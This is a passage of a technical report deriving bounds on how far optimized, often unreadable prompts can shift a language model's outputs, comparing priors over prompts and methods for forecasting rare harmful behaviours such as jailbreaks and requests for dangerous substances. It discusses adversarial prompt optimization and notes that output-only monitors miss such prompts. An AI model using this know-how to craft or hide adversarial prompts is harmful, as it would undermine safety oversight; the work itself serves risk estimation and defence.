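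The remaining tokens fell into two groups. Some were keywords loosely related to the continuation, and only a few related words could replace them, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers that could not be removed but could be replaced by almost anything. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements for each token and found that an average of 303 left the continuation unchanged, with a median of 15.

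The earlier twins study, by Melamed and colleagues, seems to contradict this. It found that optimized prompts were more sensitive than natural ones to losing a token, but it replaced every token with the same "unknown" marker. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements, so they could see that some positions tolerate many words even if they don't tolerate that marker.

Under the same treatment, nearly all natural prompts could also lose tokens without any change in the continuation, and on average 61% of their tokens were dispensable. The last token again mattered most. In these respects, the model handles the unreadable strings much as it handles ordinary text.

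Inside the model, however, the two kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, applied the twins method to 17 open models and a small one they trained on children's stories. Punctuation and nouns had the largest effects on responses to the optimized prompts, but natural prompts also depended heavily on them. The clearer difference is that the optimized prompts used words that were rarer in the training data. A simple classifier using only a few of the model's internal activations could separate optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, even though the two produced similar output.

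Kervadec and colleagues had found something similar in the OPT models. They scored how much the internal units activated by two prompts overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same kind scored between 33 and 66, while prompts of different kinds scored between 13 and 26. A monitor could use these differences if it had access to the prompt or the activations, but not if it saw only the responses.

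### What a natural twin does to the bound

An improbable prompt with ordinary effects has a much smaller limit on its responses than its surprisal suggests. The steps are derived here. Let x\* be the optimized prompt and x̂ a natural prompt that acts like it. As before, the output mixture is at least as large as its term for x̂, so

p_μ(y) ≥ μ(x̂) · p(y|x̂).

Dividing p(y|x\*) by both sides and taking logarithms gives

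log [ p(y|x\*) / p_μ(y) ] ≤ log [ 1/μ(x̂) ] + log [ p(y|x\*) / p(y|x̂) ].

Averaging over responses to x\* turns this into

KL( p(y|x\*) ‖ p_μ(y) ) ≤ surprisal of x̂ + KL( p(y|x\*) ‖ p(y|x̂) ).

The limit now contains the surprisal of the twin x̂ instead of the surprisal of x\*, plus a term for the difference between their responses. Choosing x̂ = x\* makes that term zero and recovers the earlier limit, so looking for a twin cannot make the limit worse.

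We can add a fourth prompt, D, to the earlier example with the ordinary request A and the dangerous wording C. D is a string of gibberish with a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, or a surprisal of 230 nats. A search that always returns D diverges from the prior over prompts by 230 nats, whatever responses D produces. If D produces exactly the same responses as A, which has 99% of the prior probability, those responses diverge from the mixture by at most 0.01 nats. If D acts like C, they diverge as much as C's responses do, which is at most 6.9 nats.

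For a more realistic example, suppose a 20-token optimized prompt has a surprisal of 235 nats, and its twin is a ten-token sentence at perplexity 30, with a mismatch of 4 nats. The limit falls from 235 to 38 nats. That is still a weak limit, but 34 of the 38 nats are the sentence's own surprisal and apply equally to someone who types it, so the optimized prompt adds at most 4.

The remaining 34 nats come largely from counting one exact wording. For a group G of natural prompts, the limit is log(1/μ(G)) plus the KL divergence of x\*'s responses from the group's μ-weighted average response distribution. If one prompt in a million asks about star formation in any wording, the first term is 13.8 nats.

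Unreadable variants of x\* help far less. After Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned their prompts, about eight tokens remained, each with about 300 substitutes on average, which makes around 2,400 variants that differ in one token and give the same continuation. If each is as probable as the original, counting them together lowers the surprisal by 7.8 nats, whereas a ten-token string of this kind may have a surprisal above 100 nats. Substituting several tokens at once would multiply the number of variants, but substitutions that work separately might not work together.

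The method of Melamed and colleagues can also be run in reverse, by sampling responses to an optimized prompt and searching for a readable prompt that makes those responses probable. If the fluency penalty has weight one, so that a nat of surprisal counts as much as a nat of mismatch, this search minimizes exactly the right-hand side of the twin bound. Any prompt it finds gives a valid limit, as long as the mismatch is estimated accurately.

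### When there is no twin, or only an approximate one

All of this requires a natural prompt with similar effects, and the twins studies do not show that optimized prompts generally have one. Those studies started from natural prompts and looked for unreadable equivalents, so every optimized prompt they found already had a readable counterpart. A search for the highest score has no such starting point. The machine-made prompts of Kervadec and colleagues were more accurate on average than the human ones. If a prompt does something no readable prompt does, it has no natural twin, and the only limit left may be its own surprisal.

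A plain-English prompt that acts like a given prompt can be hard to find even when one exists. GPT-4 was reconstructing prompts that were written in plain English, yet its readable suggestions were often more than ten nats away from the originals. Two sentences with the same meaning can lead to quite different distributions over whole responses.

The published divergences are also computed in the wrong direction for the bound. Melamed and colleagues averaged over responses to the natural prompt x̂, but the bound requires an average over responses to the optimized prompt x\*. Suppose x\* behaves like x̂ 99% of the time, and otherwise produces a harmful response that x̂ produces once in a trillion tries. The divergence they measure would be 0.01 nats. A hundred responses sampled from x̂ would almost certainly contain no harmful one, so the harmful behavior would not steer the search away from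 x\*.

The divergence in the direction the bound needs is larger, at 0.22 nats, but that still looks small for a prompt that makes harm ten billion times as likely. Sampling responses to x\* is the better test, since a hundred responses have a 63% chance of including a harmful one. If the harmful response occurred only once in 10,000 tries, a hundred responses would miss it 99% of the time.

A small mismatch also adds up with use. If a company gives the same prompt to k users, we can compare their k responses with k responses to a single prompt drawn from μ. The divergence is then at most the twin's surprisal plus k times the mismatch per response. At 4 nats per response, a hundred responses may diverge by up to 400 nats more than the twin's surprisal.

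A prompt that is a twin for one model may not be a twin for another. Melamed and colleagues found that prompts optimized on the smallest Pythia model had an average divergence of 13 nats on that model and 28 nats on Pythia-6.9B. Most of their Vicuna prompts transferred in a looser sense, because GPT-4 gave its top rating to the answers of most other models. But an answer can be faithful to the question without having the same probability.

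Changing the surrounding text can also break the match. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for unreadable strings that two models could translate back into the original passages, then asked ordinary questions about those passages. On simple questions about invented facts, the two models scored 93% with the natural passages and 90% with the unreadable ones. On easy arithmetic problems, their accuracy fell from 74% to 31%. Five other models fell from 98% to 80% on the facts and from 88% to 54% on the arithmetic. The strings carried much of the original meaning, since models did considerably worse with passages that had been shuffled and had junk inserted, but how well the strings replaced the originals depended on what the question required. If an optimized prompt will precede many different user questions, its twin has to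 match it for each of them.

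## Should the prior be a language model's own text distribution?

The surprisals reported so far all use a language model in place of the prior μ. A language model is the obvious candidate because it gives every string a probability, anyone with the weights can compute that probability, and the model exists before the search begins. A uniform distribution over token strings is just as easy to write down, and so is the language model's distribution conditioned on a description of the task.

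### What each prior charges for the same prompt

The limit for a known prompt x\* depends on log(1/μ(x\*)). Under a uniform prior over strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V, this term is L log V. For a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 10.4 nats per token, regardless of which tokens the prompt contains.

Under a text model, the penalty for a prompt is the surprisal reported in the last section. Uniform guessing has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size V, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, so a text model gives a smaller penalty than the uniform prior to any prompt whose perplexity is below V, and a larger penalty to any prompt above it. Cherepanova and Zou measured perplexities both below and above V with LLaMA2-7B.

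| 20-token prompts | Uniform charge (nats) | LLaMA2-7B charge (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 207 | 82 |
| Random tokens | 207 | 231 |
| Optimized | 207 | 235 |

No prior can give every string a smaller penalty than the uniform prior does, because the probabilities have to add up to one. A language model lowers the penalty for English by raising it for other strings, including many optimized prompts.

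*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) compares the text distribution with a task-conditioned one, using prompts that instruct Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether an online comment is hate speech. The "empty" prior is the probability Gemini assigns to the prompt with no text before it. The "informative" prior is the probability it assigns after a short note saying that the text to follow is a prompt for hate speech detection. In the table below, the token counts and uniform charges are this report's rough estimates, for a vocabulary of 32,000.

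| Prompt | Tokens | Uniform | Text model | Text model given the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 7 | 73 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | 7 | 73 | 44.5 | – |
| "Is this hate speech?" | 5 | 52 | – | 17.4 |
| A long question listing race, religion and other grounds | 36 | 373 | – | 83.3 |

The first prompt is about 300,000 times as probable when the note is in Gemini's context. The note makes the topic likely, so the remaining negative log-probability comes mostly from the wording. The last row shows that length matters as well as fluency. The long question averages about 2.3 nats per token, compared with 3.5 for the shortest prompt, but its total is nearly five times as large.

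### From a charge to a guarantee about the score

Researchers have mostly used these charges to study whether a prompt that does well on test questions will do as well on new ones. They use a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which takes only a few steps to derive for a single prompt.

Suppose a developer tries a prompt on N labelled examples and measures an error rate r. The true error rate R is the rate on fresh examples from the same source. If the developer fixed the prompt before seeing the examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleadingly good result:

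probability that R − r ≥ ε is at most e^(−2Nε²).

With 1,000 examples, there is at most a 0.7% chance that the measured error is too low by five percentage points or more.

A search breaks the assumption, because it tries many prompts and keeps one that did well, perhaps by luck. The remedy is to decide on a total failure probability δ and give each prompt a share of it in proportion to its prior probability, δ · μ(x). Setting e^(−2Nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives the margin for prompt x. The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all the margins hold at once:

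R(x) ≤ r(x) + √( [ log(1/μ(x)) + log(1/δ) ] / 2N ).

The search can use any method, including gradients or feedback, because the inequality covers every prompt the search could return. The only condition is that μ does not depend on the examples.

McAllester's theorem of 1999 extends this to a search that returns a distribution Q over prompts. The charge becomes KL(Q‖μ), with slightly different constants:

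average R ≤ average r + √( [ KL(Q‖μ) + log(N/δ) + 2 ] / (2N − 1) ).

When Q puts all its weight on one prompt, the KL divergence equals that prompt's surprisal.

Blind search has a much smaller penalty. If someone draws m prompts from μ before looking at the examples, each prompt can have an equal share δ/m, and the penalty is log m, or 6.9 nats for a thousand prompts of any length. If they choose the prompts after seeing the examples, the penalty is the full surprisal instead.

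In the worst case, the bound must grow with prompt length. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a bound that, like the uniform one, grows with √(L log V / N), though its main term is about four times as large. They then construct a model for which such a bound is unavoidable. For each possible set of N examples, the model has a prompt under which it solves those examples and almost nothing else. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 100 examples, a 64-token prompt is enough to produce a gap of 99 percentage points between measured and true performance. The uniform bound also covers such a model, though no real model has to behave this way.

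### The image-classifier experiments

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, were the first to get useful numbers this way. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It classifies an image by picking the class whose prompt matches best. Their greedy search extends the class prompts one token at a time, choosing from 49,408 tokens the one that gives the fewest errors on the training images. They used the resulting prompts' surprisal under LLaMA-7B as the complexity penalty and compared it with the penalty under a uniform prior. The figures below are for the larger CLIP model.

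| Image set and prompts | Training error | Test error | Uniform bound | Language-model bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greedy | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-10, handwritten | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-100, greedy | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.471 | 0.266 |
| ImageNet, handwritten | 0.243 | 0.256 | 0.448 | 0.319 |
| CIFAR-10, greedy, 20 images per class | 0.020 | 0.138 | 1.675 | 0.634 |
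| CIFAR-100, greedy, 20 images per class | 0.156 | 0.367 | 1.801 | 0.637 |

The CIFAR-10 bound guarantees an error of at most 6.3%, close to the measured 2.8%. Earlier bounds for neural networks often exceeded 100%, so they gave no information about the error. With only 20 images per class, the uniform bound is also uninformative, but the language-model bound still limits the error to at most 63.4%.

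The uniform column follows from the formula. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and ten tokens for each make 100 tokens at 10.8 nats, or 1,081 nats. The language-model column is more puzzling. The bound of 0.634 implies that the ten prompts have a total surprisal of about 139 nats, or 1.4 nats per token (a perplexity of 4). That is far below what LLaMA2-7B averaged on the prompts of Cherepanova and Zou, which was 4.1 nats per token on natural prompts and 11.7 on optimized ones. The bound for the handwritten prompts implies about 127 nats for the same number of tokens, only slightly less than for the prompts chosen token by token for accuracy.

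CLIP and LLaMA split text into tokens using different vocabularies, which may explain some of the difference but seems unlikely to explain a factor of eight. If the greedy prompts have a negative log-probability of 11.7 nats per token, the total would be 1,170 nats and the main CIFAR-10 bound would be 0.132, slightly worse than the bound with the uniform prior. The advantage of the language-model prior in these experiments therefore depends on negative log-probabilities that look too low and are worth recalculating.

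The study also has evidence, independent of the choice of prior, that the prompts overfit very little. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, accuracy on the training and test images fell together. A search that could memorize the wrong labels would have kept its training accuracy. Using only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images raised the error by less than two percentage points.

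A classifier can have a lower test error but a worse bound. With 20 images per class, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features had a test error of 0.038, compared with 0.138 for the greedy prompts. Its bound was 2.591, because its weights are continuous and its complexity penalty was much higher. All of these bounds assume that CLIP was never trained on the labelled images, which is hard to check because its training data are not public.

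### A prior that has read the task

Madras and colleagues tested a harder case, with 150 to 300 labelled comments instead of tens of thousands of images. They used automatic prompt optimization (APO), in which a language model repeatedly edits a prompt in response to its mistakes. One run maximized accuracy, and the others minimized the PAC-Bayes bound, so higher surprisal had to be offset by fewer errors. APO tests promising prompts on more examples, which tightens their bounds, so the last column gives every bound recalculated as if the prompt had been tested on 160 examples.

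| Prompt | Prior | Training error | Surprisal | Test error | Bound | Bound at 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Empty | 0.200 | 39.6 | 0.145 | 1.977 | 0.818 |
| Handwritten | Informative | 0.175 | 26.9 | 0.145 | 1.497 | 0.644 |
| Optimized for accuracy | Informative | 0.087 | 83.3 | 0.141 | 1.630 | 0.953 |
| Optimized for the bound | Empty | 0.133 | 44.5 | 0.149 | 0.882 | 0.734 |
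| Optimized for the bound | Informative | 0.131 | 17.4 | 0.112 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Optimized for the bound | Fitted to data | 0.133 | 28.9 | 0.104 | 0.695 | 0.587 |

The accuracy run found the long question about race and religion, which had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1%. The bound-minimizing run with the informative prior found "Is this hate speech?", which had a higher training error but a lower test error. A penalty for surprisal should have this effect, but the 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the penalty helped.

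The last column matches the formula printed in Madras and colleagues' paper only if we count the formula's final term once instead of twice. The printed formula gives 0.61 for the best row, but solving the underlying inequality numerically gives about 0.37, so the claim of a guarantee below one half still holds for 160 examples fixed in advance.

The prior in the last row is a long instruction that APO wrote to make four earlier successful prompts as probable as possible. Such a prior must not depend on the examples used to measure the error. If we waited for the search to finish and then chose the prior that gives its winner probability one, the bound's penalty for selection would be zero, and the bound would put the true error close to the training error however badly the prompt had overfitted. The usual solution is to fit the prior on some of the examples and measure the error on the rest,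 or to correct for the overlap. Madras and colleagues state the rule but don't say whether the earlier prompts came from separate examples, so the bounds in the last row may not be valid.

The same rule applies to a handwritten description. If someone tries M descriptions and keeps the one that gives the winning prompt the highest prior probability, they should add log M nats to that prompt's negative log probability, because averaging the M priors gives a single prior that is at least 1/M times each of them. Trying a hundred descriptions adds 4.6 nats, which is still less than the 12.6 nats the informative prior saved on the handwritten prompt.

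Conditioning on the task also changes the output mixture, which then averages over prompts that fit the description. This is harmless for hate speech classification. But a description such as "a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training" would reduce the penalty for selecting dangerous prompts only by giving them a large share of the baseline.

### The score can be accurate while behaviour changes completely

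These bounds limit how far a measured score overstates the true score, but not how far a prompt changes the model's behaviour. The prompt "Answer every question in French" may score 100% for French on both the test questions and new ones. The measured score is then accurate, even though the prompt has changed almost every response.

The surprisal appears in both kinds of limit, but only the limit on the score gets smaller with more data. A surprisal of 139 nats allows a gap of about four percentage points between training and true error with 50,000 labelled images, and less than half a point with 100 times as many. The limit on a response's probability, p_μ(y)/μ(x\*), does not depend on the number of labelled images, N, so the same 139 nats still allow a response to become 10⁶⁰ times as likely as under the mixture.

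A good average score also does not rule out rare failures. A guarantee that the average error is at most 6.3% is compatible with a disastrous answer once in a thousand uses. The PAC-Bayes guarantee applies only to examples from the same source as the data used to compute it. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimized prompts that still do well on held-out examples from the original source but get worse on harder or related tasks, often after growing longer and accumulating narrow instructions.

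The experiments are still relevant to the choice of prior, because they show that some effective prompts are more probable under a language model than random tokens are. "Is this hate speech?" has a negative log-probability of 17.4 nats and works about as well as any other prompt the search found. If useful prompts were always as improbable as random tokens, a language model would be a poor prior for any purpose.

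### Which model, and which text

The term "text distribution" doesn't specify which model to use. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how well different models predict what people type to chatbots. They computed perplexity on real conversations from WildChat, with and without first giving the model a one-line summary of what the user wanted. The base models were trained only on general text, and the "Instruct" model was trained further as an assistant. UserLM-8b is their own model, trained on the users' side of WildChat conversations.

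| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity given the user's aim | Charge for 20 tokens, without and with the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Base | 98.3 | 48.1 | 92 and 77 nats |
| Llama3.2-1b-Base | 37.7 | 29.1 | 73 and 67 nats |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 26.2 | 21.4 | 65 and 61 nats |
| UserLM-8b | 5.6 | 4.3 | 34 and 29 nats |

The surprisal of an ordinary 20-token message differs by 57 nats between the first model and the last, a factor of about 10²⁵ in probability. That is more than twice the difference between the surprisals of optimized prompts under the uniform prior and under LLaMA2-7B. A larger model isn't always a better prior, since the 8-billion-parameter base model predicted users' messages less well than the 1-billion-parameter one. Anyone who reports a prompt's surprisal should therefore name the model, and should not choose it after seeing which one gives the smallest value.

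Every model assigned the user's messages a higher probability when given the user's aim, which supports a task-conditioned prior. But GPT-4o wrote the summaries of that aim after reading the whole conversation, including the messages the models had to predict. That is fine for training a user simulator, but a developer who wrote the task description after reading the winning prompt would be breaking the rule about reusing data.

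### Chat models and the user's turn

Most models that people prompt today are chat models, and their training gives little reason to expect good predictions of what users write. This weakens the case for using the same model as the prior, though doing so would be convenient. Developers usually train a chat model to predict only the assistant's turns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this prompt masking and says it keeps the model from learning to predict users' queries. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model whose developers masked both the user's instructions and the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

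The practice is not universal. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the user's text as well, though still not on the special tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compares different weights for the prompt and the response across five models and finds that a low to moderate weight on the prompt works best. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a small gain from keeping the user's text, with an average of 39.4 against 38.7. So whether a chat model was trained to predict users' text depends on a decision that its developer may not have published.

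But masking doesn't erase what a model learned from general text. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, let it continue, and collected 4 million plausible user questions this way. The paper reports that the method works even for models trained with masking, and suggests that these models retain some of the instructions they saw. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. That makes the questions good training material, but as a baseline they could contain far fewer dangerous requests than some services receive.

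Later turns are harder. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open models each answer a question and then write the user's next message. When the models always chose the most probable token, most produced almost no genuine follow-ups and instead repeated the original question, continued as the assistant or wrote planning notes. At temperature 1, where each token is drawn with the probability the model gives it, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of genuine follow-ups on grade-school mathematics rose from 0% to 22%, while gpt-oss-120b's stayed at 0.1%.

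This failure adds few nats to the penalty for a genuine follow-up. If 22% of the prior's probability is on genuine follow-ups, removing everything else would lower that penalty by only log(1/0.22), or 1.5 nats. At 0.1%, the reduction would be 6.9 nats. The failure damages the baseline more, because 78% of the "users" in the first mixture, and nearly all of them in the second, do not behave like users.

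### Special tokens and prompts with zero probability

Masked training often leaves special tokens out of the loss, so a chat model's probabilities for them may mean little. The simplest remedy is to treat the opening marker as given and compute the probability of only the user's text. This probability should still include the end of the turn. Without it, the result is the probability that a message begins with the prompt's words, and these probabilities sum to more than one over prompts of different lengths. If the search can put special tokens inside the prompt, for instance to fake the start of the assistant's answer, the prior has to cover those strings too.

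Common sampling methods cause a worse problem. Many samplers discard improbable tokens before each draw, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. The discarded tokens then have probability zero. As *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) points out, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single discarded token makes the surprisal infinite. Always choosing the most probable token leaves only one possible prompt and gives all others infinite surprisal. An optimized prompt full of strange tokens will almost certainly contain one that these samplers discard.

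If the candidate prompts come from the truncated sampler, using the full distribution as the prior avoids an infinite penalty. Keeping at least 95% of the probability at each step raises a token's probability by a factor of at most 1/0.95, so a 20-token prompt becomes at most 2.8 times as likely. Truncation therefore adds at most about one nat to the penalty. The penalty can be infinite only when the truncated distribution is the prior and the prompt came from somewhere else.

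*Sparse Text Generation* describes the standard repair of adding a small amount to every token's probability and rescaling. If the uniform distribution gets 1% of the weight at each token, a discarded token has a negative log probability of 15 nats. That is fine for one odd token, but twenty add up to 300 nats, far more than the 207 under a uniform prior. For prompts that are strange throughout, it is better to mix distributions over whole prompts, with 99% of the prior on the text model and 1% on uniform strings of the same length. The negative log probability of any 20-token prompt is then at most about 212 nats, even for the optimized prompts that reach 235 under LLaMA2-7B alone, and it rises by only 0.01 nats for readable prompts.

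### Using a text model as the prior

The best argument for a text model over a uniform prior is that it gives a more useful baseline, although it also reduces the charge. Under a uniform prior, p_μ(y) describes how the model responds to random tokens, and a developer can't learn anything about ordinary behaviour from a multiple of that, however small the factor. A text model at least produces sentences, and a developer can sample prompts from it, run them and estimate how often something bad happens. It also reduces the charge for readable prompts by more than 100 nats at 20 tokens. Where the search has a known purpose, a description written in advance can remove about ten more.

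One argument against using a language model's text distribution as the prior is that it penalizes prompts for being improbable text, regardless of what they do. A gibberish prompt that acts like an ordinary sentence gets a large penalty, while a fluent request for something dangerous gets a small one. If the model's training text contained many such requests, the penalty is even smaller, and the baseline already includes the danger. The penalty also varies by tens of nats depending on the model chosen.

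These faults matter little for comparing readable prompts from one search, provided the developer fixes the model and the task description in advance and mixes in a small share of the uniform distribution. The text model is much harder to defend as the baseline for a safety claim. A base model sampled without a prompt mostly produces passages like those in its training text, and a chat model produces the kind of user message its training made likely. In both cases p_μ(E) is the rate of bad events for an imaginary population of users, and multiplying it by n doesn't bound the risk for real users.

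## Could the prior be the prompts people send, or the shortest description?

The main problem with using a text model as the baseline is that its prompts don't come from real users. The distribution of prompts that real users send avoids this, and it gives n a natural meaning, the number of prompts a service receives. Another candidate gives higher probability to prompts with shorter descriptions, regardless of what people type. As before, steps without a cited source are this report's own derivations.

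### A deployment as n draws

Let μ be the distribution of prompts that people send to a deployed model. If each of n prompts, considered alone, follows μ, then the n exchanges are draws from P(x, y), and the worst of them is the best-of-n pair under a score that rewards harm. The chance that at least one exchange contains the bad event E is therefore at most n · p_μ(E), even though nobody is searching for it. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At a billion independent prompts a day, an event with a rate of one in a billion has a 63% chance of happening at least once on a given day.

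The rate p_μ(E) has no value until someone specifies μ. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made a formally specified input distribution part of the problem. Their better methods also needed μ(x) to calculate the estimate. These methods searched for prompts that produce a rare output, in one case with an adaptation of GCG, and then weighted each success by the prompt's probability under μ divided by its probability under the search. The paper used eight artificial distributions with independent tokens, such as random hexadecimal characters, and models of one to four layers.

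User logs supply samples from μ but no formula for μ(x). Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid needing this formula by fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and estimating the rare event's probability under that distribution. They report that searches over inputs often find no trigger for the rarest outputs, and so return an estimate of zero. Their experiments use small models and a given input distribution.

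### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a test of hundreds of queries to forecast rare behaviours in a deployment of tens of thousands. The forecast starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is often small but not zero. When Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests and always took the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

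Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. It is roughly the value to expect from the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line log(1/n) = aψ + b. They fit a and b, extend the line to the size of the deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

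Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, the surprisal of the behaviour falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2 nats. If log surprisal is a straight line against log n, surprisal falls by a third of its remaining value with every tenfold increase in n. The forecast elicitation probability is then 0.0022 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000.

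This forecast is compatible with the factor-n bound, since Q(n) can never exceed n · p_μ(E). But it shows how inaccurate a test's estimate of p_μ(E) can be. If the line continues, p_μ(E) is about 1.3 in a million, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from queries rarer than one in a thousand, so a test of 1,000 queries will usually miss most of that share.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models and their base versions. With tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude,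 so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten.

A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals, rather than users, wrote the queries, 100,000 for each substance, from a short instruction. The prior in these experiments was therefore the text a language model writes when given a task description. Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two such priors, based on whether many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would give the higher maximum on a fixed budget. This choice was right in 63% of 223 settings, and in 79% of those where the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100.

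Real prompts have been harder to extrapolate from. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset. They scored each prompt by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the typical forecast.

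That test used only 44 prompts to fit the line, far fewer than Jones and colleagues used. In a separate analysis of a harmful-word score, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were on average too low with 1,000 fit prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Forecasts can be too low because the sample is missing a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred.

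Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a query, with no attempt at a jailbreak, could change the probability of a harmful response by orders of magnitude. A test set with the right topics but the wrong phrasing may therefore estimate p_μ(E) poorly.

### Searchers and copied prompts

A person who optimizes a prompt does not draw it from μ. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries follow the same distribution, but they warn that real adversaries may adapt to the model. They also note that optimization can find behaviours too rare ever to come up in practice. For example, LLaMA2-7B gives one of the 20-token optimized strings a surprisal of 235 nats. If users typed the string with the corresponding probability, it would appear about 10⁻⁸⁸ times on average in a century of a billion prompts a day. It is therefore irrelevant to ordinary use, although an attacker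 needs to find it only once.

User logs can't show how improbable such a string is either. If a prompt is absent from N independent log entries, its probability is probably below 3/N, but it could be arbitrarily small. The limit for a known prompt, p_μ(y)/μ(x\*), requires a lower bound on μ(x\*), which the prompt's absence from the logs can't provide.

The prompt's probability also changes once somebody publishes it. Suppose a service receives a billion prompts a day and has one bad event a day. Someone posts an optimized string that causes the event nine times in ten, and soon one prompt in 100,000 is a copy of it. The service now has about 9,000 bad events a day. The KL divergence of the new distribution of prompts from the old one is only about 0.002 nats, even if the string's old probability was 10⁻¹⁰². Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related general result. However small the KL divergence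 between the test and deployment distributions, the worst scores in testing and deployment can be arbitrarily far apart if the deployment is large enough.

People send the same prompts repeatedly. Schwarzer and Niekum used 121,097 toxic English prompts from WildChat in one experiment and 85,601 in another, after removing exact duplicates. If both experiments started from the same set, 29% of the prompts were repeats. Removing duplicates is reasonable when testing a forecast, but it changes μ, because a popular jailbreak then counts only once, however many people send it.

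If a developer updates μ after the string spreads, the string's charge falls to log(100,000), or 11.5 nats, while the baseline rises about 9,000-fold. If the developer keeps the old μ, the baseline stays low but no longer describes the users.

### Probabilities from code lengths

A description-length prior starts from a prefix code and doesn't depend on what people send. The code assigns each prompt a string of bits, its codeword, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. For four prompts, the codewords could be 0, 10, 110 and 111. A reader can therefore tell where each codeword ends without a separator.

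Imagine flipping a fair coin until the results spell out a codeword. A particular codeword of length l appears with probability 2⁻ˡ. Two different codewords can't both appear at the start of the same sequence of flips, since one would then be the beginning of the other. The probabilities therefore add up to at most one, which is Kraft's inequality:

sum over all prompts x of 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1.

In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Any prefix code gives a prior μ(x) = 2^(−l(x)). If the probabilities sum to less than 1, we can assign the remainder to a default prompt. Each bit of the codeword adds 0.69 nats to −ln μ(x).

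The universal prior uses computer programs as the codewords. The programs are written in a fixed language in which no valid program is the beginning of another. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, and the prior of x is 2^(−K(x)). A short program can compute the first thousand digits of π, so a prompt consisting of those digits has a small K(x) and a relatively large prior.

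The appeal of this prior is that no computable prior beats it by more than a fixed amount. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the theorem. If a program f computes a probability f(x) for every string, then

K(x) ≤ log₂(1/f(x)) + K(f) + a constant,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. One way to describe x is to give the program for f, followed by x's codeword in a code built from f. The universal prior also gives some probability to every possible prompt. Wu and Hilton suggested using a distribution "wide enough" to cover anything a model might meet in deployment, to check whether a model that behaves well in testing would ever do something catastrophic.

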